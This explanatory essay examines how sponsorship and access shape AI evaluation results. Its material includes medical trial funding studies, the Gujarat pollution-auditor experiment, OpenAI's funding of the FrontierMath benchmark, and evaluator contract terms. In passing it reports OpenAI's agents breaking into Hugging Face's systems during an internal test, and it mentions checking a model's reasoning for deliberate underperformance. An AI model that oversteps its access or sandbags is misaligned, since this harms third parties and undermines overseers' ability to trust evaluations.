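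Sponsors can also influence the design of a study, especially the choice of what to compare their product with. The same review cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that in most of the industry-funded trials, the company compared its drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons would show whether a competitor's drug was better. An AI company could do much the same by paying for a comparison between its new model and its previous one.

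Researchers have more freedom in how they interpret results. A group that measures a harmful-answer rate of 10% can write that the model handled nine in ten dangerous requests safely, or that an attacker needs about ten tries on average to get a harmful answer. Both descriptions are correct, but they would lead to very different headlines.

The hope of further work can affect all of these choices. Suppose it leads each of the twenty groups to count one in ten harmful answers as harmless. The average rate of harmful answers falls from 10.5% to about 9.5%, a much smaller change than the company produced by picking five groups. The numbers are invented, but they show why a check for misconduct could miss most of a funding effect.

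### What sponsored drug trials report

The best-known evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

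The review reports its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored and other studies had the feature equally often.

| Feature of the study | Papers combined | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
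| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. It doesn't mean that drugs appear 27% more effective when their makers pay. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make favourable results much more common or less common.

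Poor methods don't explain the difference. The review found that sponsored and other studies were about equally likely to have problems with randomisation, patient dropout or unreported outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard tools for assessing bias cannot detect whatever makes sponsored results more favourable.

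Quality checklists can miss a sponsor's influence on the findings. They cover whether researchers ran a trial properly, but not whether the company picked a weak competitor for comparison or left another trial unpublished. The reporting forms for AI evaluations have a similar weakness. A developer could complete every field about tasks, graders and token budgets, and readers would still not know which groups it chose not to fund.

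Interpretation seems to be part of the problem, since the last row of the table shows that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. But only six papers measured this, and judging whether a conclusion matches a result also takes some interpretation.

Lundh and colleagues found a correlation between sponsorship by the manufacturer and more favourable results. They wrote that sponsorship "leads to" such results, but their data don't show this. Companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case the favourable results could be right.

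### The same drugs with different sponsors

Researchers can test that explanation by holding the drugs constant. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors compared the same pairs of drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

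Across the whole sample, drugs beat the placebo (or the least effective drug, if a trial had no placebo) by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. When the drug's own manufacturer was involved, the advantage was larger by 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of that average. The drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in the trial, compared with an average of 39%. These results are much better evidence that sponsorship caused the difference than the simple comparison is, because the drugs and their competitors were the same.

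Oostrom then looked for the cause of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs were similar in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness, and adjusting for features like these reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and this pattern was weaker for drugs without a sponsor. When Oostrom added data from unpublished trials, most of the effect disappeared.

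Many of these trials may have been fine individually, as in the example of the twenty groups, but many others were missing. Oostrom's sample contained results for just 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010. The sponsorship effect was smaller among registered trials, and it shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration before a trial started. Other things about medical publishing changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. Sponsors may also have designed their trials differently in ways that Oostrom couldn't observe, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

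The paper also partly supports industry's defenders, since companies did tend to fund trials of more effective drugs. But they also tended to choose weaker competitors for comparison, so simply comparing sponsored with unsponsored trials can't separate the effect of picking better drugs from the effect of picking weaker competitors.

*Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) found no clear sponsorship effect in trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The study combined 183 trials, 146 of them with industry sponsors, and accounted for each trial's drug and dose. The average change in LDL cholesterol differed by only 1.77 mg/dL between sponsored trials and the others, with an uncertainty range from about 11 mg/dL in one direction to about 8 in the other. Earlier researchers had found that head-to-head statin trials tended to favour the sponsor's product.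 Naci and colleagues argued that this happened because some statins at some doses really do work better. They also found no sign that companies preferred easy comparisons, since about 44% of industry trials and 43% of the others used a placebo or similar control.

These results came out before the Cochrane update and contradict it less than they first seem to. Naci and colleagues studied one outcome, a blood measurement, and had only 37 trials without industry sponsors. They didn't measure whether the written conclusions were too generous. Statins also lower cholesterol reliably, so a company probably has few disappointing trials to hide. Antidepressant trials give much less predictable results, and a company that runs several can expect some to look better than others by luck.

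Other recent comparisons have had mixed results. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of other trials. The ratio, 1.27, is the same as in the Cochrane review, but the gap was not statistically significant within smaller groups of similar trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found practically no association between industry funding and the size of the reported effect in cardiovascular trials. But 88% of its trials had industry funding, and its authors say the comparison group may have been too small to show a difference.

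The medical evidence supports a funding effect on average, but the effect differs greatly between fields. In the psychiatric trials, selective publication is the best-supported mechanism. For AI, this suggests worrying most about tests with noisy scores that a company can run many times in private, because it can then choose which scores to publish. The company has much less to choose from if a test gives the same score every time.

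### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Drug companies choose which trials to fund, so even Oostrom's comparison could miss a hidden difference between trials. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues avoided this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by randomly varying how auditors were hired and paid. They studied factory audits, not research on test methods, but few studies show so directly how the way people get work and pay affects what they report.

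In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements.

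The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants into a new scheme, which changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Payment.** The auditor's fee came from a central pool. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
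- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors in the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The old system was very unreliable. When the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of plants outside the new scheme, they found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. In their research summary, Duflo and colleagues say that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

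Under the new scheme, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. These firms were fairly impartial when their incentives changed, even though psychologists had suggested that impartiality is impossible for auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests.

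The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

Every plant in the new scheme got the whole package of changes, so this experiment doesn't prove that auditors become honest when somebody else pays them, although people sometimes cite it as proof. If plants had still chosen their auditors, the auditors would have had a reason to please them even when paid from a central fund. If the fee had stayed at 24,000 rupees, a randomly assigned auditor might still have skipped the measurements. The researchers also changed who paid the auditors, how much they paid and, in the second year, what an auditor had to do to earn more. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too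 small to test each part separately.

The researchers also offer weaker evidence about individual parts of the new scheme. When the rewards for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants in the scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. There was also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system. Both findings concern checks and rewards for accuracy, so neither isolates the effect of having someone other than the plant pay the auditor.

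Back-checks would also catch less in AI evaluation than in Gujarat. An auditor and a checker who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers because they follow the same standard procedure. But two honest groups using different methods can test the same model and get 1% and 20%. A second team that repeated the first group's method would confirm the 1%, so the check would not catch a sponsor who had chosen a gentle method. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

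### Evidence about AI research

The medical and environmental studies above can show how a funding effect might arise in AI research. They do not establish whether one exists or how large it is, because none of them compares the results of language model evaluations with different sponsors.

Much of the argument about AI relies on analogies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares today's evaluators with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of bad mortgages. According to the paper, letting AI companies shop around for evaluators poses the same danger.

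Some empirical evidence supports the credit-rating half of the analogy. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This supports the idea that hope of further work affects judgment, and it separates that mechanism from the others better than the Gujarat experiment does.

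Still, the analogy with rating agencies is loose for research on methods. The agencies sold grades that banks needed before they could sell their securities, while a university team that develops a test for contamination publishes its code and doesn't sell grades. The analogy fits much better when an evaluator assesses one company's model for a fee and hopes to be hired to assess the next one.

Researchers could study AI evaluations directly by copying Oostrom's design and comparing scores for the same version of a model on the same benchmark under different sponsors. The ICML study of evaluators and their funders and the Evaluation Cards database would provide some of the data. But few scores in the database have a matching score from another organisation, and without the test settings, researchers couldn't tell whether a gap came from the sponsor, a larger token budget or a better harness.

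The sample would also need to be fairly large. Suppose 85% of sponsored evaluations and 67% of others were favourable, as in the trials of biologic drugs. Researchers would need about 85 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The system cards in the ICML study cite only about 166 outside evaluations. That would almost be enough if companies had funded half of them and all were independent of each other, but the same evaluators often appear more than once, so the number of independent observations is much smaller.

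Anyone studying this question would also have to decide what counts as sponsorship. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing medical trial protocols, notes that financial support can be indirect, such as free drugs, equipment, statistical analysis or help from medical writers. The AI equivalents are credits, early access to models and advice from a company's engineers. A study that counted only cash grants would put many teams with substantial company support in the unsponsored group, and would probably underestimate any effect of sponsorship.

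Individual cases, such as the Microsoft fellows' criticism of the industry's safety benchmarks, show that company money doesn't always buy agreement. But a moderate funding effect would still allow such exceptions, just as Effexor lost two of Wyeth's 14 trials.

### Which way would the bias run?

A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective and safe, but an AI developer may want a high score on one test and a low score on another, and on some tests it could benefit from either.

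| Result | Why a developer might welcome it | Choices that make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| High scores in coding or mathematics | Customers and investors want capable models | A strong harness, many attempts, a generous token budget |
| Few harmful answers | Reassures customers and regulators | Single attempts, familiar requests, little effort to get around the safeguards |
| An alarming ability, such as skilled hacking | Suggests that the model is powerful | Extensive elicitation, early access for evaluators who look for striking abilities |
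| A dangerous ability just below the company's own threshold | Impresses people without triggering costly restrictions | Ending elicitation early, or setting the threshold after seeing the score |

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, which is the kind of test in the first row. The Cochrane review applies most naturally to the second row, because a low rate of harmful answers resembles a favourable result on a drug's safety, but the review's evidence was weakest on harms.

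Alarming results are harder to attribute to the source of funding, because media attention gives evaluators a reason to look for them whoever pays. Leicht argues that the press and social media reward findings about frightening abilities, and that misbehavior in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as misbehavior in 50%. When Leicht was writing, no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release, so a frightening finding rarely had consequences for the developer.

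Test results can matter more to developers now that several companies tie release decisions to thresholds of dangerous capability. A score above the threshold may mean expensive security, restrictions on customers or a delay. The developer might therefore prefer a score slightly below it, much as the auditors in Gujarat favoured readings just under the legal limit. These sources contain no evidence that AI companies steer results in this way, but it would be hard to detect while a company keeps the threshold secret, as OpenAI did with the biology tests for gpt-oss. Outsiders who knew the thresholds for many evaluations could look for a cluster of scores just below them, which is how the researchers in Gujarat noticed the pattern in the audit reports.

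Competition gives manufacturers another reason to make their own drugs look better. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 39% for drug pairs that included trials without a sponsor, but 83% when all the variation came from trials funded by rival manufacturers. Two AI developers could compete in a similar way if each sponsored benchmarks that compared their models. Averaging the two benchmarks might cancel some of the bias, but a buyer who saw only one would be badly misled.

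High scores are good for the company on some tests and bad on others, so a study of AI funding would have to define a favourable result for each test before looking at the scores. Suppose company money raises scores on coding tests by five percentage points and lowers measured rates of harmful answers by five points. A study that averaged all the scores would find no effect, even though both changes benefit the sponsors.

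A neutral comparison group is also harder to find in AI testing than in medicine. Medical studies can treat a university or government trial as roughly neutral because its funder usually has no stake in either drug. Leicht points out that many AI evaluation organisations get their money from the same sources as groups that campaign for mandatory testing. A foundation that worries about dangerous AI may prefer to fund people who find danger, for reasons as honest as the company's when it picked the five lowest estimates. If the foundation funded the five groups with the highest estimates, their average would be 18%. A reader who compared this with the company's 3% would correctly conclude that funding made a difference, but neither number would be close to 10.5%.

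## What happened when OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark?

In 2024, OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI then announced a record score on the benchmark before many of the mathematicians who had written the problems knew it was involved. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could also see most of the answers. Epoch AI has since confirmed all of this, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained its model on the problems or that the score was false.

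### The commission and the o3 announcement

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can grade it. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Their problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to rule out contamination.

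The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. Epoch AI asked before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't receive permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The original paper therefore didn't mention OpenAI.

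On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". This could have meant anything from advice to full funding, and it gave readers no indication that OpenAI owned the problems.

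### The mathematicians' complaint

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the online forum LessWrong that contributors hadn't known OpenAI was involved. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's account of the post. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six significant contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

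Six people out of more than 60 are too few to show how common this view was. Still, a mathematician might reasonably write problems for a neutral test but refuse to write them for a company that could use them to improve its products. Others might have agreed but asked for more money. The secrecy prevented them from making this choice, whether or not it affected o3's score.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He thought Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to tell people, especially the mathematicians. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.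 The contract explains why the public didn't learn OpenAI's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for leaving many contributors unaware that any AI company was paying.

Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used the FrontierMath problems to train o3. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom the title quotes, wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and any direct or indirect use of the material in training. But Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, publicly denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

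### What OpenAI could see

Although OpenAI owned the problems, Epoch AI could test any company's model on them and publish the result. But Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test itself every time it changed a model, while Google, for example, could only get a score from Epoch AI.

The held-out set was meant to let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. It wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. In January 2025, Besiroglu described the set as "unseen" by OpenAI, but Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out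 problems.

OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, to go with the original Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems as examples. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division of the rest:

| Private problems | Number | Can OpenAI see the questions? | Can OpenAI see the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared with OpenAI | 237 | Yes | Yes |
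| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared with OpenAI | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

The Tier 4 arrangement gives better protection because a company can't hire mathematicians to work out the answers to questions it has never seen.

### The promise not to train on the problems

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI also agreed verbally not to use the FrontierMath material to train its models. This was a weak safeguard because outsiders had no written terms to read, and even a written promise would have been hard to check.

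The promise also did not rule out other uses. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another forum post, points out that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a separate model that grades steps of reasoning, and then used that grader to improve o3. More simply, a company could test several versions of a model on the benchmark and keep the best.

Suppose each of ten versions of a model can solve 20% of such problems on average. On a set of 180, chance would typically move a score by about $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 180}$, or three percentage points. If the ten scores varied independently, the highest would be about 24.6% on average. If the company reported that score, it would overstate its model's ability by almost five points without training on any of the problems. Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same problems, so the effect would usually be smaller. Besiroglu's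 description of the promise doesn't cover this kind of use, but McAleese's denial does, since he said the data hadn't guided o3's development at all.

### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

Epoch AI published the results of its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The released model solved about 10% of the problems, less than half the share that OpenAI had announced. The two tests differed in at least four ways, so the gap is less damning than it looks.

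The amount of computing was probably the main reason OpenAI's score was higher than Epoch AI's. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let the model do an unusual amount of work on each problem. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) noted that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI may also have used a better harness. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest these explanations.

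The two organizations also used different sets of problems, with OpenAI using 180 from November 2024 and Epoch AI using 290 from February 2025. A score of 25.2% on the first set means that o3 solved about 45 problems. If the later set included all the earlier problems and o3 had solved only those same 45, it would still have scored 15.5%. The different problems could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

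Finally, OpenAI had changed the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, had tested o3 before its release and said that every released version used less computing power than the one it tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

These differences are enough to explain the lower score without misconduct. The higher score remains unconfirmed, because Epoch AI tested a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated. The 25.2% is also much less useful to customers, who couldn't buy the version that achieved it. OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by announcing the 10% and the 25% together, with the computing budget for each.

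### Evidence about training

The set OpenAI used for the o3 announcement is labelled 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the announcement. That left little time to train o3 on the finished set, which makes extensive training on it less likely, although OpenAI could have received some of the problems earlier.

The held-out problems provide better evidence, at least for later models. A model that had learned the solutions should do better on the shared problems, but on Tier 4 two later models did better on the held-out ones. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. The held-out problems may have been easier for these models, which could hide a small benefit from access.

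On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI reports that neither this difference nor the one on Tier 4 was statistically significant. Because so few problems were held out, the margin of error on the gap of 10 percentage points is about 15 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with an advantage of 20 points.

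These comparisons can't rule out that OpenAI trained the December version of o3 on the problems, because they involve models that OpenAI released much later. They do give some reason to doubt that OpenAI has been training its models heavily on the Tier 4 solutions. OpenAI's access to the problems is not enough to show that it trained o3 on them.

### Epoch AI's new rules

After the complaint, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025, Sevilla admitted that OpenAI being the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. For future benchmarks, he committed Epoch AI to keeping ownership and giving AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company. He also wrote that Epoch AI planned to name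 the funders clearly whenever it released another benchmark.

These rules didn't change the terms for Tier 4, which Epoch AI was already building for OpenAI. Access was still unequal, but this time mathematicians and readers could find out about it. Epoch AI (2026) describes Tier 4 as an OpenAI commission, and its benchmark pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

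Epoch AI has applied similar openness to other paid work. When xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, Epoch AI disclosed both, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, which xAI can hardly have wanted to advertise. (Technical errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally had to count those as failures.)

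Its financial disclosures are less complete. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists three projects for OpenAI: developing FrontierMath, a 2026 audit of its data, and a program for checking answers to a newer set of problems. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for work that companies commission, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch AI's budget comes from OpenAI. It also lists substantial support from elsewhere, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

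### Errors in 42% of the problems

The benchmark also had errors unrelated to the secrecy about its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

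As with SWE-bench, errors in the benchmark could cause correct answers to be marked wrong. After the corrections, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so there is no obvious sign that the audit favoured OpenAI, which paid for audit work on the data in 2026. The errors make o3's announced score of 25.2% harder to interpret. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct, so the score may have understated what the model could solve.

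OpenAI's exclusive access probably made these errors harder to find, because competitors who wanted to challenge its record couldn't compare the questions with the solutions. A confidential outside review, like the one OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, might have caught some of them earlier.

The faulty answers could also help to show whether a model had memorised the solutions. A model that had memorised a wrong answer would tend to repeat it, while a model that worked through the problem would more often give the right one. Epoch AI could check its old test records for answers that match the faulty ones, and OpenAI could do the same for o3's December run. A few matches wouldn't prove anything, since a model can make the same mistake as the mathematician who wrote the solution, but a large number would be suspicious.

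### Access to newer problem sets

In July 2026, Epoch AI released FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that mathematicians haven't solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. Epoch AI owns the set and sells access to the verifiers to anyone, but OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A company with the verifiers can check as many attempts as it likes on its own computers, while others have to rely on Epoch AI's tests. OpenAI therefore still had an advantage, although its competitors could now buy the same access.

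Epoch AI went further in September, when *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems and the code for running the test are public. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announcing mathematical breakthroughs often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what they spent. The new benchmark gives every model one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt.

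A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, for a score of 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all the attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems at least once. Epoch AI published these results in a separate table, with the number of attempts and the cost of each solution, and kept Astra's official score at 3%.

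## Can research be independent when the company controls access and publication?

The independence of research depends on who controls publication as well as who pays. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, but Epoch AI kept the right to publish whatever it found, and it published a score of 2%. METR took no money from Anthropic to test Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

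A company that pays researchers nothing can still decide whether they may use an unreleased model, which internal records they see, and which of their findings count as confidential. It can also ban them from its ordinary products. Suppose a nonprofit takes no payment from a company but expects to test ten more of its models, and believes that publishing one harsh paragraph carries a 10% risk of losing access to all of them. On average, it would lose access to one model by publishing the paragraph. If a milder paragraph would tell readers nearly as much, even a conscientious evaluator might choose it, because testing the next model could protect the public more than the harsher wording would.

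METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, described a similar pressure after investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Reuters reported that the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

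METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they said that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Few evaluators admit this so openly. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody tells them so.

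### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test models before release. Some excerpts use the term "supplier" for the evaluator and another uses "researcher" and "receiving party", so they probably come from at least two agreements. There may be no evaluator who is bound by all the excerpted terms.

The evaluator may use its work for research, academic publication and teaching, but not commercially. Depending on the agreement, it either keeps this right or receives a licence back from OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. A start-up that built a new hacking test under these terms could write a paper about it but might need further permission to sell the test to Google.

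The evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording doesn't limit its reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer. Even a review for accuracy can turn into an argument about interpretation, such as whether a safeguard that fails in 10% of attempts is weak.

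**Results from unreleased models.** OpenAI's confidential information includes its non-public models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date the evaluator wants to publish. The definition applies to each version and snapshot separately, so waiting for a model's release may not be enough. For example, OpenAI never released the version of o3 that it demonstrated in December 2024, so under this definition, results from that version would have stayed confidential even after customers could use o3.

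The same is true of versions without safeguards, which a company doesn't intend to sell. Evaluators may get their most informative results about hacking or viruses from these versions, and would then have the least freedom to publish those results.

**General confidentiality.** The evaluator must also keep secret what it learns about OpenAI's business, technology, customers and finances, as well as its own work product and the terms of the agreement. The duty doesn't cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received lawfully from somebody else. Because the terms are secret, an evaluator can't show readers its contract to prove how free it was, so it is useful that OpenAI chose to publish excerpts.

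**Time limit and exceptions.** Only one of the excerpts limits confidentiality to two years, and that limit doesn't cover trade secrets. The same excerpt exempts non-commercial research publications if OpenAI has approved the information in them or if that information came from a publicly available version of the technology. These terms are more generous than the requirement to get approval for every publication. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

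OpenAI defends these terms mainly by arguing that confidentiality agreements allow it to share things it would otherwise withhold. It has given evaluators early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards. In several cases it has also shared the model's intermediate reasoning, which evaluators can check for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly. OpenAI also names three reports that evaluators published after OpenAI reviewed them: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on o1.

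The argument about access is good, since an evaluator who never sees a model has nothing to publish about it. The three reports show that OpenAI does approve publications, but not how often it refuses them or how much it changes them. If OpenAI had blocked a fourth report, the evaluator might not have been free to say so. OpenAI could remove this doubt by publishing how many reports evaluators submit each year and how many it approves, changes or refuses.

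A company doesn't need a veto to check for factual errors, either. OpenAI could send its corrections to the evaluator, and the evaluator could publish any it rejects, with its reasons. A company has a stronger case for vetoing the publication of a narrow class of secrets, such as the details of how it trains a model.

### The autumn 2026 negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

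Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is less control than OpenAI had under its published contract terms, but those terms were for testing models before release, and OpenAI may use different ones for evaluators who work inside the company.

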